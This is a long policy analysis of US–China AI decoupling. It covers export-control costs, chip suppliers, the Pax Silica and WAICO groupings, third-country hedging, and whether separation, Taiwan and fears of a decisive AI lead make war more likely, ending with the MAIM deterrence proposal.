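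The World Economic Forum has also published estimates with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Its *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the present cost of economic fragmentation at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or 0.2% to 0.3% of world output. In the worst case, the cost would reach $6.9 trillion, or 6.4%. Sixteen months earlier, its *Economic Costs of Fragmentation Could Eclipse Those of 2008 Financial Crisis* (2025) put the worst case at $5.7 trillion.

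NERA, the economics consultancy that did the modelling, describes that worst case as a complete break between an Eastern and a Western bloc. Countries in neither bloc would then lose the most, 10.7% of output, because trade makes up a larger share of their economies. But the policies already in force reduce growth most in the West, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 in the East and in neutral countries. This is probably because American tariffs raise prices for American buyers. The World Economic Forum estimates that real wages in the United States are 0.33% lower for low-skilled workers and 0.66% lower for high-skilled ones.

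These figures can't be ranked or added together. The IMF's percentages describe how far output would eventually fall below its expected path, EY's trillions are investment over 25 years, and the World Economic Forum's present-day estimate is an annual loss that includes the effects of tariffs between allies. Each also covers a different kind of separation, and none isolates AI. The $23.6 trillion figure, for example, includes the cost of making toys and car parts at home, so it can't be used as the cost of the chip controls.

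In all the models, costs rise steeply as a split widens. The World Economic Forum's worst case is more than 20 times its estimate of the present cost. In the IMF's 2021 model, China's loss from misallocation in a split with the United States more than doubles if other countries are forced to align with one side.

### What happened to American suppliers

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American companies after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list.

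They first looked at share prices around 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. They estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then compared the predicted movement with what happened around the announcement. Within 20 days, the shares had fallen 2.5% more than predicted. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and there was no sign of it in the ten days before the announcement, so the listing is the likely cause.

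The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the revised version of the study (Crosignani, Han and colleagues), also reports the $130 billion figure. This total is a one-time fall in value that reflects the losses investors expected in all future years, so it isn't comparable with an annual loss of sales or output.

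The researchers then compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on a list. Both groups faced the tariffs of the 2018–2019 trade war, so tariffs are unlikely to explain the differences. After a customer was listed, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 7.1% relative to the comparison group. Banks lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment did not clearly change.

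This part of the study could exaggerate the losses because of how it handled Chinese customers that were listed several times under different names. The researchers dropped 16 of the 145 cases because the first listing had not produced the supplier's steepest fall in share price. They report that including those 16 made the results noisier but didn't change the overall findings.

The suppliers pulled back from China further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers, even excluding listed customers, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, gives two possible reasons. A listing may have made suppliers more aware of the risk of future controls, or they may have feared that other Chinese customers would resell their goods to a listed company.

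Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers made up for this by finding new customers in the United States or friendly countries within three years of a listing. They counted customers, not sales, so a supplier could have sold more to the customers it already had. But the fall in revenue suggests that few sold enough to compensate.

Chinese buyers adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. They also seem to have bought more from foreign companies that the controls did not cover. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the listed buyers, especially companies in countries allied with the United States. ASML, for example, kept selling lithography machines to China for years before the Dutch government restricted them. Some of the sales that American companies lost therefore went to companies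 in allied countries, which reduced China's losses.

A US Census Bureau paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), found similar side effects after Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014. The affected American companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies are now exposed to these effects.

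Critics of the controls also worry that lost sales will leave American companies with less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and investor calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found that investment was stable, although lost income can take years to harm research.

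### A forecast for chipmakers, and the boom that followed

In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a more pessimistic forecast for the chip industry. Its *Decoupling Risks* estimates that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion in the first year if they stopped selling to China altogether. They would also spend about $14 billion less on research and employ 80,000 fewer people, and other American industries would lose almost 500,000 jobs.

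China bought $151 billion worth of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. To get these results, ITIF assumes that the companies would lose all of those sales and find no other buyers. It also assumes that they would keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, that jobs would fall in proportion to revenue, and that each lost job in the chip industry would eliminate 5.7 more elsewhere. The estimated damage is therefore proportional to lost sales, so losing half of the sales does half of the damage. In ITIF's mildest scenario, where Washington only blacklists certain buyers, American companies lose $7.7 billion.

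ITIF also estimates that South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of the lost sales, European companies $15 billion, Taiwanese $14 billion, Japanese $12 billion and Chinese only $9 billion. This assumes that each country's companies would take over American sales in proportion to their present market share, and that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. Washington already uses that rule for advanced chips. If it applied the rule to these sales too, foreign companies would gain less, and China would have to make more of the chips itself or go without them.

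ITIF calls full decoupling hypothetical and acknowledges that existing controls are much narrower. It nonetheless concludes that Washington should keep controls "to a minimum".

A year later, growth at Nvidia, the industry's largest company, made the forecast loss look small. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The increase in revenue, about $59 billion, was three-quarters of what ITIF expected the whole American industry to lose in a year. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company has also raised its commitments to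 buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion.

The boom contradicts ITIF's assumption that chipmakers would find no other buyers. When customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer at about the same price. The controls then cost Nvidia very little and don't threaten its research budget.

But Nvidia might have earned even more during the boom without the controls, and if demand for AI chips weakens, many of its former Chinese customers will have moved to Huawei. The boom gives other American chipmakers less protection. ITIF estimates that $9.7 billion of the lost sales would be analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature. AI data centres have no use for most of these chips, so Nvidia's new customers are of little help to the companies that make them.

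### Would such costs stop a government?

Supporters of the controls consider lost sales the wrong measure. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, argues that what matters is how American companies stand relative to their competitors. If foreign companies sell China what American companies are barred from selling, China reaches the frontier sooner and eventually displaces American products in other markets. On this view, the main lesson of the New York Fed study is that Washington should get its allies to impose the same controls, which would also stop their companies from taking the sales.

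None of these studies estimates the value of the security that controls are meant to provide, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose American leaders think that losing the AI race to China would leave the country permanently worse off by the equivalent of 20% of its output. A measure that permanently costs 0.7% of output, as misallocation does in the IMF's aligned China–US split, is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing by at least 3.5 percentage points. A split that costs 5% has to reduce the chance by at least 25 points.

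Existing controls would be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Even ITIF's figure of $77 billion is only about a quarter of 1% of American output, so a reduction of just over one percentage point would justify it. A government that isn't very frightened could accept that cost, but only if it believed that the controls make the country safer. They might not, for instance if they make Beijing more willing to take risks.

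These figures suggest that cost limits how far a separation goes but is unlikely to prevent one. In 2021, IMF researchers pointed out that decoupling made every major technological power poorer in their model, and that the motives for it were mostly not economic. Washington introduced its broad chip controls the following year, and Beijing has accepted lower profits at Chinese companies to make China more self-reliant. But neither government has tried to end all trade with the other, which would cost many times more.

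How suddenly and visibly a cost arrives also seems to affect how governments respond. The magnet shortage of 2025 was sudden and easy to blame on one decision, and Washington made concessions within months. Slightly lower wages and a slow loss of foreign knowledge are harder to notice and to trace to the controls. Losses to a few large companies fall in between, because those companies can lobby. The H200 licences offered Nvidia some of its market back and the government a share of the revenue.

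In all six of the IMF's 2021 scenarios, misallocation costs China more than the United States. Under friend-shoring with regulatory barriers, China loses nearly seven times as large a share of its output as the United States does. An American official who cares mainly about relative power could see these results as a reason to decouple further. Countries that trade heavily with both sides have the most reason to object. If they have to choose a side, Korea loses almost three times as large a share of its output to misallocation as the United States does, and Germany loses nearly five times as large a share.

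## Whether other countries will take a side

Korea and Germany would lose far more than the United States if they had to choose a bloc, yet the United States can't complete the decoupling without countries like them. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states host data centres. Most other countries matter as customers, because their purchases pay for the next generation of chips and models and help determine which country's products become the standard.

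A third country can weaken technological decoupling by selling China what the United States withholds, by letting restricted goods pass through its ports, or by buying from both sides. The United States and China have each formed a group to win such countries over.

### Two groupings with one member in common

Washington's grouping, Pax Silica, has grown since its declaration was signed on December 12, 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the countries that signed with the United States that day: Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Netherlands, which was not an original signatory, joined in June 2026 along with Germany, Greece and the European Union. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due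 to join the same week, and Italy's entry in July brought the total to 25.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage" joint work on everything from refining minerals to building frontier models, agree that economic security requires fewer "excessive dependencies", and say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't name China, list any restricted goods or forbid members from joining another grouping. The European Commission has confirmed that it isn't legally binding. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members did agree on lists of restricted goods.

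Ten members went further on November 15, 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration covers ports, energy systems and raw materials as well as chips, but it contains no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the Financial Times. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed.

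Washington has offered little public money so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records in Panama to find suspicious shipments. If it works, other countries could use the same system to catch diverted chips.

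Beijing's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement a year later, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It will be based in Shanghai. Xi has used it to promote Chinese open-weight models, and it offers its members a say in international rules for AI. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, so a government could reasonably see the two as serving different purposes.

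As of October, Kazakhstan was the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica. Beijing has not attracted Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands to WAICO, and their companies control the inputs China most needs. But roughly 140 of the United Nations' 193 member states have signed up to neither group.

### The letter to 35 partners

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners that they could not belong to both groupings. According to the report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*, the letter was addressed to the 35 countries behind a June "AI Opportunity Statement". Some of them had not joined Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It did not mention China, but it ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict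 with our own".

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that members would get access to shared AI investments, but Washington would exclude any country that also joined the Chinese organisation. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first.

Governments said little in public. The State Department declined to discuss leaked documents, and Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not reply to Reuters. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology. Nearly three months later, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country as having partnerships with both sides. The European Commission said in October that it had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to *EU Joins U.S.-Led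 Pax Silica* (EconoTimes, 2026), so it did not have to decide whether to join.

European governments have argued more about the American grouping than about the Chinese one. France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". Three days before the San Francisco signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to the new text, including fears among some EU members that its broad wording would limit their freedom to regulate technology. But the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within the week.

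The draft letter would require exclusivity that no signatory of the original declaration accepted. Washington has also made loyalty less attractive. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. Four days later, the new American chip rule imposed extra licence requirements on chips going there. Washington was worried about diversion, but other governments could conclude that membership doesn't guarantee access to chips.

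### An ally with a chokepoint industry

China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands gives up real income when it restricts those sales. Korea worries about similar losses because Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China. These allies comply partly because they share some of Washington's concerns and rely on it for defence. Washington can also punish companies that don't comply, since their products contain American technology.

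Whether an ally should hold back also depends on what other suppliers do. Suppose two allies make machines that can replace each other, as ASML and Japan's Nikon do for some older kinds of lithography. Suppose also that a working embargo is worth 20 to each ally, but works only if both refuse to sell. An ally that sells while the other refuses earns 16, and the one that refuses gets nothing. If both sell, each earns 10. Each ally should then refuse only if it thinks there is more than a 71% chance that the other will too. If Washington threatens a penalty of 6 for selling, the threshold falls to 29%. Modest American pressure can therefore sustain an embargo if the allies want it to succeed.

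When allies make different things and China needs all of them, one ally's refusal to sell is enough to stop Chinese production. Each ally would therefore prefer another to refuse and bear the losses. An ally that goes first also risks Chinese retaliation.

The Dutch government faced such retaliation in 2025 over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. Washington had put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2024. Dutch court documents show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape a planned extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries. Washington published that extension, the Affiliates Rule, on September 29. The next day, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let the government block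 or reverse Nexperia's decisions, and a court suspended the chief executive a week later. The minister said he had acted because of serious failings in how the company was run, and denied that Washington was behind the decision.

On October 4, Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's operations in China, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Relief came largely from a bargain between the United States and China. At Busan, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's shipments resume. The Dutch suspended their order on November 19, but Nexperia's European and Chinese operations remained in dispute and had stopped working as one company.

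The case gives allies a reason to be careful about acting first. The Dutch took the most visible step and carmakers in neighbouring European countries faced the shortages, while Washington was able to trade away its own rule a month after publishing it. An ally could respond by moving only when others do, which the San Francisco working groups might make easier, or by doing as little as Washington will accept.

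### A buyer with no frontier lab

Most governments have no chokepoint to protect or frontier lab to promote, and they want cheap AI that nobody can switch off. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some commentators in India saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Such a club can be worth joining even if it offers few benefits, because a country outside it is more likely to be targeted.

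A country buying AI can't fully trust either the United States or China as a supplier. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 shut out users in allied countries too, and China has considered limits of its own. So even a modest second supplier would help a buyer a lot, as it does in Clayton and colleagues' model.

The European Union is trying to create such an alternative at home while staying in Pax Silica. EconoTimes reports that it plans up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, and expects to choose the companies to build them by early 2027. Europe would control the buildings and the computing time, but the centres would probably still run mostly on American chips. They would therefore protect Europe better against losing a cloud service than against an export ban.

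The two powers offer many buyers different products. The United States has the better chips, and China has cheap models that anyone can download. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can run a Chinese model on Nvidia's processors, and choosing one bloc would mean giving up either the model or the chips.

### A state that gains from both

Kazakhstan shows how much a country can get by refusing to choose a side. RUSI reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200s, although the first started late because it had to wait for an American licence. The country's two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by the American company Meta. In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a data-centre complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The plan is for 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors and $10 billion of investment,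 40 times the announced Pax Silica fund.

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. Three weeks later, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at an AI conference in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI industry. Tokayev's government wants AI to reduce the country's dependence on oil, which makes up about half of its exports, and wants a say in the rules.

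Washington seems to have plenty of leverage over Kazakhstan. The processors planned for Ekibastuz would easily give Kazakhstan more computing power than Huawei's site in Horinger, and it can't get an equivalent from Huawei, which has none to spare. If Washington made Kazakhstan choose and backed the demand with licences, Kazakhstan would have a strong reason to leave WAICO.

Yet Washington also wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and expelling the country from Pax Silica could send more of them to China. Washington can also address its main worry more narrowly by using the November chip rule to limit Chinese companies' access to Ekibastuz, whichever organisations Kazakhstan belongs to. This may be why Kazakhstan has kept both memberships, though the State Department may just be slow to enforce its position.

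Other trading countries face the same incentive, as Malaysia did in the IMF's model of a split between China and the OECD. But Kazakhstan's minerals make its position unusually strong, and a country with less to offer might get an ultimatum.

### Can a bloc keep out free models?

Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), an opinion article by Mustafa Bilal, points out that AI models are much harder to control nationwide than hardware. If Washington wanted Pax Silica members to avoid Chinese open-weight models, each government would have to monitor which models thousands of companies downloaded and built on. Developers can also modify a model and rename it. Even American companies use Chinese models, so Washington would be asking its partners to accept a restriction that it hasn't imposed at home.

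Governments can still keep Chinese models out of some important places. They can ban them from public offices, as Georgia's university system did with DeepSeek, and they can put conditions on military and infrastructure contracts. The United States could also make licences for large data centres depend on which models they run. This rule would cover a national cloud provider but not a small company with a few servers. It would also make American chips less attractive to buyers, some of whom want them to run cheap Chinese models.

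Open-weight models therefore make a complete bloc unenforceable, but they don't prevent a bloc built around chips. A country could buy all its processors from one side and still use models from both. The draft letter fits this situation because Washington can easily see which organisations a government has joined, but not which models the country's programmers use.

This could change if Beijing decides to keep its best models at home. Foreign users could go on running the versions they had already downloaded, but those would soon be outdated. Buyers would then depend on whichever supplier still offered them current models, so Beijing's decision would divide countries into blocs more firmly than Washington could.

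### Does hedging steady the rivalry?

Countries that deal with both powers keep some trade going between the two and make a complete break more expensive. They also give each power a reason to behave well, since a power that cuts off its customers without warning loses them to the other. Data centres in third countries can also provide some information about their Chinese customers.

But chips also leak through these same countries. Washington responded to diversion and renting in Southeast Asia with the November rule, so hedging helped bring about another round of separation. In terms of durability, hedging seems to prevent a clean split while giving both governments new reasons to tighten their rules.

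Hedging can also turn into an auction. If Washington and Beijing each think a country's exclusive loyalty is worth 10, the country can play them off against each other until one offers nearly 10, and the winner gains almost nothing. If both let the country belong to both blocs, they could buy its minerals and sell it technology on ordinary terms. The country itself does best when the rivalry is strong enough to bring in offers but not so strong that it has to choose, so it has little reason to help end the rivalry.

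For now the United States has more to offer other countries, because China can provide cheap models and a seat in Shanghai but few advanced chips. If both powers had chips to spare, a seller that insisted on safety testing or outside inspection could lose the sale to one that didn't. Washington faces little such competition for the largest data centres, so it could attach safety conditions to them today, and may find this much harder once Huawei has chips to export. However, the June statement that preceded the draft letter committed nearly three dozen governments to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

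## Whether separation makes war more likely

Some trade still flows between the two powers, partly through third countries, and many scholars think such trade helps to prevent war. If they are right, decoupling is dangerous even where it achieves its technical aims. Others think that depending on a rival makes states fearful, so separation could calm both sides. AI also adds a motive for war that has little to do with trade, since a state may fear that its rival will soon gain a lead too large to resist.

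### Does trade keep the peace?

In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell argued that war between industrial countries had become futile even for the winner, because it would destroy the trade and credit that made both sides rich. Four years later Britain went to war with Germany, one of its largest trading partners. Angell had not claimed that such a war was impossible, and later supporters of the "commercial peace" claim only that governments with a lot of trade to lose should fight less often. By that reasoning, cutting trade removes a restraint on war.

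Realists, who explain relations between states mainly by power and insecurity, see dependence as a source of conflict. Kenneth Waltz, a realist, argued that countries in close contact have more to quarrel about. A country that needs a rival's goods may also try to seize their source before the rival closes it. On this view, two powers that need little from each other can leave each other alone. The United States and the Soviet Union did so, although nuclear weapons explain their restraint at least as well.

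Statistical studies haven't settled whether trade makes war less likely. In the 1990s John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that traded more had fewer military disputes, while Katherine Barbieri found that heavily interdependent pairs had more. Countries that expect to fight may also stop trading beforehand, so low trade may be a result of hostility as much as a cause of it.

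The political scientist Dale Copeland combines the two views in his trade expectations theory, which he set out at length in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Dependence makes peace more likely when a state expects trade to continue, and war more likely when it expects to lose access to things it needs.

Suppose a war would be worth −10 to each of two countries. The first depends heavily on a foreign supplier, so it gains 10 if trade continues and loses 30 if the supplier cuts it off. The second depends less on the supplier, so it gains 4 or loses 8 in the same two cases. The table shows what each country can expect from staying at peace.

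| Chance that trade continues | Heavily dependent country | Less dependent country |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | −10 | −2 |
| 30% | −18 | −4.4 |

When the expected chance of continued access is 90%, both countries prefer peace, and the dependent country has more to lose by fighting. Below 50%, the dependent country prefers war. The less dependent country always prefers peace, because it would lose only 8 even from a complete cutoff. Decoupling is therefore most dangerous partway through, when a country no longer expects access but still needs the goods.

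China has been in roughly that position with advanced chips since 2022. But war between nuclear powers could easily do far more damage than any embargo. If war were worth −40 in the example, even the dependent country would never choose it. Copeland's theory is a reason to expect more pressure for war during a separation, but it doesn't show that the pressure is strong enough to cause a war.

### The oil embargo of 1941

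Critics of economic pressure most often cite Japan's attack on the United States. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from American suppliers. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed permission to spend its dollars on oil. Roosevelt seems to have intended to allow some sales, but officials never released the money, and the freeze became a full embargo. Britain and the Dutch took similar steps.

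Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, less if it fought a major war. Its leaders could see that each month of waiting would weaken them. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer Southeast Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

The chip controls resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. In both cases, a rising Asian power depends on America and its allies for an essential input, and Washington withholds it. Officials also made the 1941 policy harsher than the president apparently intended, much as a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security set off the crisis of October 2025.

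But Japan was already conquering its neighbours, and the embargo was a response to that. Losing oil also hurts sooner than losing chips, because a fleet stops once it has burned its fuel. Japan could hope to capture oilfields and pump from them, whereas an army that captured TSMC's factories would struggle to run them without foreign engineers, spare parts and chemicals.

China also has a better alternative to war than Japan had. Huawei can make processors, though worse than foreign ones, whereas Japan had almost no oil of its own. Beijing also held back purchases of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests it was not desperate for foreign chips.

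The 1941 oil embargo on Japan was in one respect less dangerous than today's chip controls, because Washington let Tokyo know what would restore the oil, chiefly withdrawal from China. Japan's leaders found those terms intolerable. Washington has set no such terms for the best AI chips, so Beijing can't end the controls by changing its behaviour.

Trying to stop China's oil imports, which supply about 70% of the oil it uses, would be a closer parallel to the 1941 embargo. The chip controls threaten China's future position much more than its present ability to function. They resemble the embargo only if Chinese leaders think that falling behind in AI would be as disastrous as running out of fuel.

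### Taiwan and its "silicon shield"

A war between the United States and China would most likely begin over Taiwan. Supporters of the "silicon shield" theory think the island's chip industry makes such a war less likely, because China would hesitate to attack a supplier it needs, and the United States, which needs the chips even more, would defend it.

The export controls weaken China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. TSMC can't make advanced AI processors for Chinese designers without an American licence, so China would lose few of those processors if the Taiwanese factories stopped. China still buys many other Taiwanese chips, and a war would disrupt its shipping and exports, so it still has much of its reason for restraint. But Nvidia relies on TSMC for its best processors, while Huawei now uses a Chinese manufacturer. A war that closed the Taiwanese factories would therefore hurt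 American AI far more than Chinese AI.

Closing TSMC would still be a poor reason for Beijing to start a war, because it would slow the growth of the American lead for a while but wouldn't reverse it. On Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei would need about 25 years to produce as much computing power as Nvidia does in one, and existing American data centres would keep running. Beijing would find such a war attractive only if it believed that another year or two of American growth would settle the contest for good.

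New American plants weaken the other half of the shield, which is America's reliance on chips made in Taiwan. In March 2025 TSMC said it would raise its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. The more chips it makes there, the less a war over Taiwan would damage the American economy, and the less sure Beijing can be that Washington would fight. But Beijing would also find it harder to extract concessions by threatening a blockade, and Washington could defend the island with less fear of ruining its own industry.

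These changes happen at different speeds. China has already lost access to the best Taiwanese chips, while America will need Taiwan's factories for years. During that time, America has a strong reason to fight for factories that China has less reason to spare.

But the shield may never have been very strong. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty and long predates the chip industry. During a crisis in 1996, Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, when TSMC was nine years old and nobody thought the American economy depended on it.

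Decoupling may matter more through its effect on economic threats. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Taiwan to explain deterrence. Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do if China attacked the island, but it implies that it could intervene militarily and impose severe economic costs. Decoupling weakens the economic threat, for the reason Fishman gave, so Washington has to rely more on the threat of force.

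### Fear of a decisive lead

China might also attack to stop the United States from building very powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that such AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. At worst, a rival might fear "trampling", in which the United States uses that advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

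According to Patell and Guest, Chinese leaders would have this motive only if they believed that such an advantage is possible, that America is on course to get it, and that America would use it to dominate them. They would also weigh the chance that an attack would work against the losses it could bring.

Suppose China would suffer a loss of 100 from being trampled, an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it, and the expected loss from attacking is 10. An attack then makes sense if China thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If Chinese leaders consider each of the three beliefs 50% likely given the ones before it, the chance of being trampled is 12.5% and they hold back. If they put each at 80%, it is 51% and they attack. If Washington could then lower just the third figure from 80% to 30%, the chance would fall to 19% and they would hold back again. This is why Patell and Guest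 think partial reassurance could be enough.

Nuclear deterrence makes an attacker fear retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for this. An attacker wins a prize V if it destroys the enemy's weapons, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers a loss D from nuclear retaliation. The attack uses resources worth I in either case. If waiting is safe, attacking is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 100, V must exceed about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10% chance.

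The paper argues that this logic fails in a race to AGI because waiting isn't safe. It assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no second strike. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too.

That assumption is doubtful, because America and China would both still have nuclear weapons. For it to hold, AI would have to make those weapons useless, for instance by finding missile submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every warhead. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the mere impression that a rival could find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence.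 Governments would then put their forces on higher alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. However, the paper notes that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, leaders would be most tempted to attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

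*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader might therefore be the one to attack, contrary to the usual assumption that the country behind is the greater threat. This is presumably because the leader would by then know what AGI can do, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

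If belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, warning governments about it carries that risk. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to officials how much AI may change the world, or say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Saying little would leave governments unprepared for accidents, and the leading companies' own predictions make it impractical to keep governments ignorant.

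So far, China's fear of falling behind seems limited. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Ferguson thinks models such as Mythos could already frighten Beijing into acting over Taiwan. Mazarr's account is better supported, but one dramatic American advance could change the opinions it describes.

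### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this fear as a deterrent. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence if it could sabotage the project first. If every government knows this, none should try to gain it. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

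Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to sabotage a project before it succeeds. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with a model's training to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. If those failed, a government could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

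This works only if each government can see what the other is building. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, and spies can also follow what leading scientists are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two powers to add inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, so that neither attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

Deterrence also requires each side's projects to remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they are, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The original proposal favours building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

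The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research without human researchers. They consider this the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and also a likely way to lose control.

### Could either side see the line and enforce it?

Much of the important progress in AI would be invisible to a rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that a better algorithm needs no new building. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although American intelligence agencies had watched Chinese AI for years. Arnold worries about both missed breakthroughs and false alarms, for example if Washington interpreted chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as preparation for superintelligence.

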